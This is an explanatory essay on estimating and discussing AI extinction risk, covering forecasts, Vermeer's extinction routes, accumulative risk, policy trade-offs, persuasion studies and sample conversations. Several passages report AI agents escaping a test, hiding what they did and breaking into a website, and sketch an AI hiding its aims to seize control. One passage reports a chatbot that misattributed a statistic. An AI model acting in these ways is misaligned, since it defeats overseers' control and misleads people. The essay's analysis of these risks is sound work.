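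Geoffrey Hinton called his own estimate of 10 percent "not unreasonable", then said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. He told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a laboratory "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The public hears it as a safety engineer's warning about an aeroplane, which nobody would board at those odds.

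Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable past cases. Scientists can calculate some risks from theory, such as asteroid impacts, but no theory describes how societies and superintelligent machines would behave. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the release of certain models, owes them a better justification than someone's guess.

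They are right that these numbers lack the support people usually expect behind a percentage. Price answers that governments often have to act on rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers put it at about one in 100. Nobody had run large trials to settle the matter, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

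However, the engineers understood the part that failed and had warned that its rubber seals might not work in the cold. Nobody can yet identify a comparable weak point in a superintelligence, so Price's example supports listening to specific warnings from people who know a system well more than it supports a general estimate of the probability of extinction.

Tetlock's new project partly addresses this problem. Its AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, such as AI causing the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Harford points out that people can observe these, and that they may provide evidence about larger ones. If such losses happen much more often than forecast, there will be good reason to raise *p*.

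Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Estimating tractability means answering a conditional question about how much a law or a research programme would change the chance of catastrophe.

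### How AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who calls extinction estimates prophecies, worked with two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, to examine whether an AI could succeed in causing human extinction. They set aside how probable extinction was and whether an AI would attempt it. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one that would prove them wrong.

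*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer's article in Scientific American, reports that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

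To cause human extinction, an AI would have to acquire that aim, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps by accident, and says it is "not absurd" to think that AI might kill us all.

This is more informative than another percentage, because it identifies what people could watch or restrict, such as the production of those gases. But the study's standard for extinction is very high. The disease that leaves 800,000 survivors doesn't meet it, yet that disease would kill more than 7.999 billion people, and the calculation at the start of this section would barely change. The study also leaves out a permanent loss of control in which most people survive, and it covers only three routes. Nobody can test whether a superintelligence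 would find a fourth, so Vermeer's complaint about untestable assumptions also applies to confident reassurance.

### A low bar for a large loss

Price thinks people demand too much evidence before they take extinction seriously. His slogan is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments already follow this rule. They test many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

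Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide to how much risk of human extinction is acceptable. About one flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and he thinks the risk of extinction should be no higher. By that standard, even the superforecasters' estimated risk of 0.38 percent is about 38,000 times too high.

The usual objection is that this reasoning would justify attention to any disaster someone can imagine. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to harm a trillion people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but if he makes the threat large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to outweigh the money. Price grants that this is a fair point but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. The claimed probabilities are indeed far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor dispute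 whether they deserve belief.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, compare the argument to Pascal's wager, which says it is rational to believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Anyone who fully accepted that reasoning would become a monk. They note that most AI researchers do not want governments to outlaw AI chips or control research the way they control nuclear weapons, and infer that these researchers do not believe extinction is likely. But someone might take a risk they consider serious, as people at Anthropic say they do, because the benefits are large or rivals will go ahead anyway.

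The problem with infinity does not arise when the loss is 8 billion lives. If *p* is one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, so the faulty system with its 100,000 victims comes first even before we consider tractability. The problem returns if we also count everyone who might ever be born. If extinction would prevent 800 trillion future lives, the loss is about 100,000 times larger, and almost any probability is enough to put extinction first. Whether to count those lives is a moral question, so surveys of AI researchers can't settle it.

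People who want faster AI progress can also appeal to an imagined disaster, by saying that a pause might prevent AI from stopping a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. To weigh that disaster against one caused by AI, we need evidence about how each would happen. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the actual routes to a catastrophe, and predicts that this will usually reveal useful precautions that are less sweeping than either side supposes. By this standard, losing control of AI is a more serious possibility than an alien invasion, because researchers have observed early forms of some of the steps, such as agents leaving a test and hiding what they did.

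Price's principle is also a weaker guide to spending than it seems. At his one chance in 10 million, the expected loss is 800 lives. That is reason enough to investigate the risk, but not to put it before a harm to 100,000 people. Richards and colleagues similarly want some research on extinction to continue, but they don't think it belongs among the world's highest priorities.

### When present harms are the route to the large one

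Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the two harms may not be separate, as the calculation has so far assumed. A *decisive* existential risk is the possibility of a sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An *accumulative* one builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change has a similar structure, since no single car journey does noticeable damage.

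Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments cannot restore order because hardly anyone believes them, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars. The story involves no superintelligence, and society might have survived any one of these problems alone.

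A critic could reply that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, especially given Vermeer's calculation that a few thousand survivors might be enough for humanity to recover. The 2040 story is a thought experiment and includes no estimate of how likely such a collapse is.

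Suppose the idea is right, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that accumulated harms will kill 8 billion people. If fixing the faulty system removes 1 percent of that chance, it saves 80,000 expected lives in addition to the 10,000 people it spares directly. The research on misalignment then has to match 90,000 expected lives instead of 10,000, so its break-even probability rises from 1.25 percent to 11.25 percent.

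But a critic of extinction estimates should hesitate to use this argument, because it multiplies a very small, invented probability by 8 billion, as the arguments about superintelligence that critics reject do. It also doesn't apply to every present harm. A fake sexual image can ruin a teenager's life without making a power grid less secure, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks could become existential. A government that ranked present harms by their contribution to a collapse might neglect that teenager, and Whittaker's complaint that people's injuries are treated as important only when they threaten everyone would apply again.

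Catastrophes short of extinction are easier to reason about. Talking Points Memo gives the example of an AI system taking over the electricity grid in the Pacific Northwest and locking everyone out. People would probably regain control, but the damage would be severe, and engineers can investigate now how it might happen. Narayanan and Kapoor agree in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that societies spend far too little on such dangers. In 2019, before Covid-19, an international report warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Governments did not follow most of the advice they received. We can judge that a bad decision without estimating the chance of extinction.

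### Measures that serve both concerns

Some measures are worth taking across a wide range of values for *p*. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, suggests borrowing practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as building in backups, watching continuously for faults and revising the rules as evidence comes in. Medicines regulators, for example, keep collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale.

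Incident reporting would do the same for AI. One office could receive reports of both a hiring program that rejects disabled applicants and an agent that escapes from a test. It could warn others who use the program and other laboratories that run similar tests. The reports would also give forecasters the evidence they need about smaller losses.

Outside testing also serves both concerns, since an independent team needs access to a model whether it is checking for racial bias or for the ability to break into networks. But the two kinds of test require different skills, and a model that passes one may still fail the other. A law that required only "an audit" could leave either danger unexamined.

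Two thirds of the researchers who answered a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the world. Making companies legally liable works best for present harms, because nobody could sue after an extinction and a company can't pay for damage worth many times its assets. Liability can still reduce the larger risk if the carelessness that might lead to a catastrophe also causes smaller accidents, because having to pay for those gives companies a reason to be more careful.

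Vermeer adds measures that have nothing to do with AI, including reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases and improving monitoring for new diseases. These would help whether the threat came from an AI, a government or an ordinary virus.

### Where the two concerns conflict

Other choices help with one concern but make the other worse. Richards and colleagues give the example of models that anyone can download. Restricting these models makes sense if the worry is that an AI will spread beyond human control, or that a criminal will strip out its safeguards, because nobody can recall a model after its release. But outsiders can inspect an open model for bias, and small firms can use one without depending on a few giant companies. Restricting open models could therefore make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

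A similar conflict arises over who should be in control. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks require central oversight like the system that limits nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks require many bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find. A country could have both, but strict central control might leave a handful of companies and officials in charge of the most powerful systems. The MIT panel ranked this centralisation of power second among its worries.

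Legislators must weigh present harms against future ones when they decide which systems a law covers. A clause that applies only to the largest models would miss a small program that turns away tenants. One that applies to decisions about housing and jobs would miss a dangerous agent that a company is still testing internally. Legislators can pass both clauses, but an agency with 20 inspectors must still decide how many to assign to each.

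Kasirzadeh and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023 and found that a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. This suggests an additional researcher might achieve more by working on extinction risk, because few people have tried the obvious ideas. However, the review did not count work that companies publish themselves, and a field may also be small because nobody has found a way to make progress in it.

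Work on present harms and work on future ones both usually have diminishing returns. The first few people who test a hiring program will probably find its worst faults, and the twentieth may find nothing new. The same is true of people who look for signs of deception in a new model. A funder with 20 posts to fill would therefore rarely do best by putting all of them on one problem, even if she were sure which was worse.

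## How a non-specialist can discuss each objection

Two people who disagree about AI risk are unlikely to settle the matter in one conversation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 forecasters and specialists spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 looking for the source of their disagreement and finished almost as far apart as they began. The 11 sceptics spent a median of 80 hours each on the project, and the 11 concerned participants a median of 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. But three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to the risk, not because of the sceptics'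 arguments.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. But different evidence would have persuaded them. The sceptics gave little weight to theory and said they would change their minds if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves or avoiding shutdown. The concerned group cared more about whether researchers were learning to give AI the aims they intended. So a person can repeat the argument that convinced her for weeks without addressing the other person's doubts. It is more useful to ask what would change the other person's mind.

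Someone should ask the same sceptics that question again. Since 2023, AI agents have escaped from a test and broken into a real website, which is fairly close to what the sceptics said would change their minds.

### Studies of persuasion

The evidence on what changes minds about AI risk is thin. Most studies are small, test written messages instead of conversations, or have no control group.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll that its organizers call small and scrappy. Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one argument for worrying about this, then estimated it again. In the main round, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percent. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy,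 merely that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people responded to it much as they did to the others. In an earlier round, with counterarguments printed below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a one-sided message may stop working as soon as someone hears the reply.

Longer texts may have more effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, the readers thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and they had less confidence in safety testing. The study was inconclusive about whether their views changed on the possibility of humans losing control of AI, which is the belief that matters most here. The questions about safety testing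 differed before and after the reading, which may explain part of the drop in confidence.

Field gave each AI specialist a randomly chosen passage to read. The passages included one by Stuart Russell, a vivid story about the near future, and a magazine article that never mentioned existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read, but only 87 participants got that far in the survey, which is too few to detect a modest effect.

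A live event seems to have raised newcomers' estimates of existential risk from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a March 2026 event at Harvard where Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who answered before and after, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The attendees chose to come, there was no control group, and Soares helped write the study.

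*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes private interviews that Vael Gates held with 97 AI researchers in early 2022. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Gates presented some of the arguments for concern. In a follow-up five or six months later, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. These results are encouraging, and the interviews were closer to ordinary life than a poll. But a lasting effect need not mean more worry, and people may exaggerate an effect out of politeness.

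The most careful experiments are about conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it, then had an AI model argue with them. Belief fell by an average of 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Halving the length of the model's replies, or presenting the exchange as a debate, made no detectable difference, although the experiment could easily have missed an effect of less than about six points.

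Conspiracy theories are only loosely comparable to AI risk. Evidence clearly contradicts many popular conspiracy theories, whereas informed people still disagree about AI, and few humans have as many facts ready as a chatbot does. Still, the result supports asking people for their reasons first, answering those reasons with relevant facts, and worrying less about charm.

Back-and-forth conversation may also help. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking with an AI about politics changed British adults' opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a single message from it. Costello and colleagues found a smaller advantage for conversation, perhaps because their single message already addressed each reader's own reasons.

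### "It only predicts the next word"

A person who worries about advanced AI should concede that a language model writes one token at a time, that its false statements can sound completely confident, and that nobody has shown it has a mind. A person who raises the autocomplete objection should concede that we can't work out which jobs a system can do just from knowing how it produces words.

A non-specialist can ask the objector, "What task would it have to do before you changed your mind?" If the objector names a task, the two people disagree about ability and can look for evidence. If the answer is "none, because it would still only be predicting words", they disagree about what counts as understanding, and may not disagree about danger at all. The worried person can prepare for the reverse question, "What would AI have to keep failing at before you worried less?" The concerned group in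 the forecasting study said that years of progress in which AI did not develop abilities such as avoiding shutdown would reassure them.

You will learn more from a small test than from an argument about the word "autocomplete". One way is to choose three tasks from your own work whose answers you can verify, and to write down beforehand what would count as success. Using made-up names and figures keeps private information out and ensures that the answer isn't already on the internet. You can then change one detail so that the usual answer becomes wrong, and see whether the model's answer accounts for the change. Three tasks will not show how reliable the system is, and a free chatbot may be much weaker than the best one available.

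Your results may also depend on your job. Kelsey Piper says in her column for The Argument that people who use AI for programming or data analysis tend to take it more seriously than people who mostly write. One reader replied that AI had introduced bugs into his project and saved him no time, and asked where all the new software was if the tools were so good.

As another test, Piper suggests asking a chatbot for a grammatical sentence that is as unpredictable as possible. She asks how a system that only produces the most likely next word could do this. Because a sceptic can answer that a surprising sentence is the likely continuation of a request for one, the test settles very little.

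The most common bad reply from people concerned about AI is that the system is conscious, or might be. This replaces a testable question with one that nobody knows how to test, and the argument for concern does not need it. It also lets a sceptic think she has dealt with the danger when she has only rejected the claim about consciousness. Even if "autocomplete" is a poor description, it does not follow that superintelligence is a few years away. Another of Piper's readers complained that people often make that jump.

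Arguing over verbs such as "thinks" is probably a waste of time too. Hou and colleagues also gave people articles about AI in two versions, one of which used human-like language such as "think". The wording made little or no difference to what readers believed afterwards, at least in a single sitting. If a colleague objects to "thinks", a non-specialist can say "computes" instead and continue the discussion.

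Anyone who prepares for a discussion by asking a chatbot should open the links it gives. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) presented a chatbot that argues that AI may kill everyone. The evidence that it worked was 24 user ratings, with a median of 5 on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". A critic who tried it reported that it attributed a figure of 69 percent and a passage to a paper that contained neither. The chatbot's maker answered that such questions rarely came up and that the chatbot's arguments were sound. Even so, a person who argues that AI is powerful by repeating a statistic that a chatbot invented gives the sceptic evidence against that claim.

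Suppose Denise, who runs the payroll for a chain of garden centres, tells her son-in-law, Owen, that AI is a glorified guessing machine, because last week a chatbot got a part-timer's holiday entitlement wrong. Owen says he believes the chatbot made that mistake, and that he wouldn't let one run a payroll unsupervised either. He asks what it would have to do to change her mind. Denise says it would have to find the mistakes she had planted in a month's payroll. They agree to try it on Sunday with made-up staff.

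"But if it finds them," she adds, "I'll believe it can check a payroll, not that it can end the world." Owen says that's fair and asks what would convince her it could do something seriously dangerous. She says it would have to get in somewhere without being let in. He tells her about the British government's test, in which two AI models took over a simulated company network in every run they finished. Denise asks whether someone had left a door open. Owen admits that a set-up error had helped the models and that nobody was defending the network, although the testers hadn't planted a way in.

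Denise decides she can't still argue that AI only guesses words and so can't do real harm. She still doubts that it could beat people who were watching for it. Owen realises he has no evidence that it could, though he had been talking as if the test proved it. They now disagree about how well AI does against defenders, which is a much better question than the one they started with.

### "The warnings are marketing"

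A non-specialist can easily concede that AI companies gain from looking powerful, that outsiders cannot check many of their claims, and that a seller's unsupported word should carry less weight. Someone who calls the concern hype should concede that some people have given up money to speak about the danger, and that officials and investors can also profit from denying it.

A non-specialist can then ask, "Would the claim be false if the speaker gained nothing?" Hardly anyone will say yes, because a claim doesn't become true or false when the speaker gains nothing from it. The question moves the discussion from the speaker to the claim, and people often find that they had different claims in mind. One may be thinking of a forecast that AI will kill everyone, and the other of a report that a model broke into a computer.

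A non-specialist can check a claim in a news story about an AI danger by crossing out every sentence that depends on the company's word. The reader can then ask whether anyone outside the company ran the test or examined the damage, who paid them, and whether someone else could repeat the work. If nothing is left, the story is a poor reason to change one's mind in either direction. The same check should be applied to a story in which an official or an investor says there is nothing to worry about.

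Citing authority alone is a mistake. A longer list of names won't persuade someone who distrusts the people giving the warnings, and sceptics can cite experts of their own. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks it is effectively zero. It is more useful to give an expert's reasons, because the listener can examine them.

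In the poll by AI Impacts, the argument from expert opinion did worse than any other at raising people's estimates. It mentioned experts who gave extinction a 5 percent chance, but the people reading it had started with an average estimate of 24 percent. A reader of the post suggested that some of them may have moved towards the experts' lower number. The poll was rough, so the result could also be chance.

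In this conversation the worried person has more to concede. Joe makes deliveries for a hardware shop that Farida manages. He shows her a clip about an Anthropic researcher who thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Farida says that Anthropic needs investors' money, so of course its staff say their product is terrifying. Joe starts to explain how senior the man is, then stops because he sees that this strengthens her point.

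"Suppose he had no shares and no job there," Joe says. "Would he be wrong?" Farida says she'd have no idea. He might be right or a crank. Joe realizes he doesn't know either, since he has never seen how the man got to 10 percent. They set the man's estimate aside, and Farida asks what evidence Joe has that doesn't come from someone selling AI.

Joe tells Farida about the OpenAI agents that got out of a test in July and broke into another company's website. Farida points out that OpenAI sells AI. Joe says that outside researchers examined what happened. Farida looks it up on her phone while he loads the van, then says she was wrong to assume the story was a stunt. But OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, so it looks to her like a firm being careless with something dangerous, and she doesn't think that justifies a figure of 10 percent.

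Joe agrees that it doesn't, and says he'll stop sending people the clip. Farida says that if firms can be that careless, she would want someone outside the firms to check the tests. They haven't decided whether the researcher is sincere, but that no longer seems to matter much.

### "Present harms should come first"

Someone responding to the objection that present harms come first should concede a specific harm, such as a program that turns away tenants, because "Yes, there are other problems" sounds like a brush-off. They should agree that the program hurts people who have little power to complain and that somebody could fix it this year. The person raising the objection should concede in return that extinction would kill those tenants too, and that caring about one danger need not mean ignoring another.

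Someone worried about advanced AI can ask which present harm would get more help if work on extinction risk stopped. A good answer names a specific budget, bill or inspector's time. If the other person can give one, there is a real choice to make, and the two can discuss what each option would achieve. If not, the complaint may be that present harms get too little help from anyone, which the worried person can usually accept. She should also be able to explain what the next pound spent on extinction risk would do.

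It also helps to ask which problems the other person means. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed up a survey in which 59 percent of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction and 26 percent disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36 percent of those who disagreed, was that other priorities were more important. Many of them had climate change in mind, so a long reply about biased hiring software would have missed their point.

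To check whether one concern is taking resources from the other, you can read the past three years of annual plans from one organisation, such as a regulator, a union or a charity you support. You can compare the money or staff it gave to harms from AI already in use with what it gave to advanced AI, and see whether one fell as the other rose. That pattern would not prove that the rise caused the fall, but the organisation may have explained its decision, and you can write and ask. At work, you can find out which AI tools your employer uses to make decisions about people, who checks the results, and how someone can appeal.

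Belittling present harms is a serious mistake for someone worried about advanced AI. A listener who is told that a fake image hardly matters next to the end of humanity may have a daughter whose classmates made one of her. The remark also confirms the suspicion that people who talk about extinction don't care about anybody in particular, and it drives away someone who might have supported independent testing or incident reports, which help with both present harms and extinction risk.

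Some campaigners make the opposite mistake. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages about AI and asked which was most compelling and which least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers, who want the public to demand stronger rules, conclude that campaigns should talk about jobs and children. The study measured which messages people preferred, not whether any message changed a belief. In a private conversation, someone who fears extinction but talks about children because that message tests better will lose the other person's trust if the real reason comes out.

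Numbers cause more trouble in this discussion than in the others, because people comparing a present harm with a future one soon reach for a probability. The claim "There is a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe us out" comes from a 2023 survey in which half the AI researchers who answered a question gave 5 percent or less, but it sounds like a measurement. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the problem with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and two are blank, but you can't see the other three. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six, and a single figure would hide how little you know. Most of the uncertainty about AI is of this kind.

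The way a pollster asks can also change the answer. People in the AI Impacts poll gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from a row of buttons, two of which offered ranges below 5 percent. So when quoting an estimate, it helps to say who made it, when, and what event it covers. The same applies to a sceptic's claim that the chance is practically zero.

People may not need to agree on a number for the risk. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity as to a 25 percent chance.

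In the last conversation, Bernadette and Hugh are trustees of a small legal advice charity that has received an unexpected £20,000. Hugh wants to give it to a campaign for limits on advanced AI because, he says, there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and no other cause is nearly as important. Bernadette asks who measured that chance. Hugh admits that nobody did, that the figure is what the typical researcher guessed in a survey, and that he should have said so. But he says even a much smaller chance would be terrible.

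Bernadette agrees that it would. She also has 40 tenants on a waiting list, all refused homes after a screening program scored them badly, and £20,000 would pay someone to take up most of their cases. "What would it do for your campaign?" she asks. Hugh works out that it would cover about a tenth of one year's budget, and he can't say what more the campaign would achieve with it. He says the money should go to the tenants.

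The campaign is collecting signatures from charities for a letter that calls for independent testing of AI systems and a public office to collect reports of failures. Hugh then asks Bernadette which of her tenants would lose out if the charity signed. She had been about to say that campaigns like this take attention from her clients, but she can't think of one who would lose anything. Signing would take her an afternoon. She worries that the law might cover only the largest models and leave out a cheap program that a letting agent uses. Hugh hadn't thought of that. They agree to sign if the campaign adds a line about housing and jobs, and Bernadette offers to write it.
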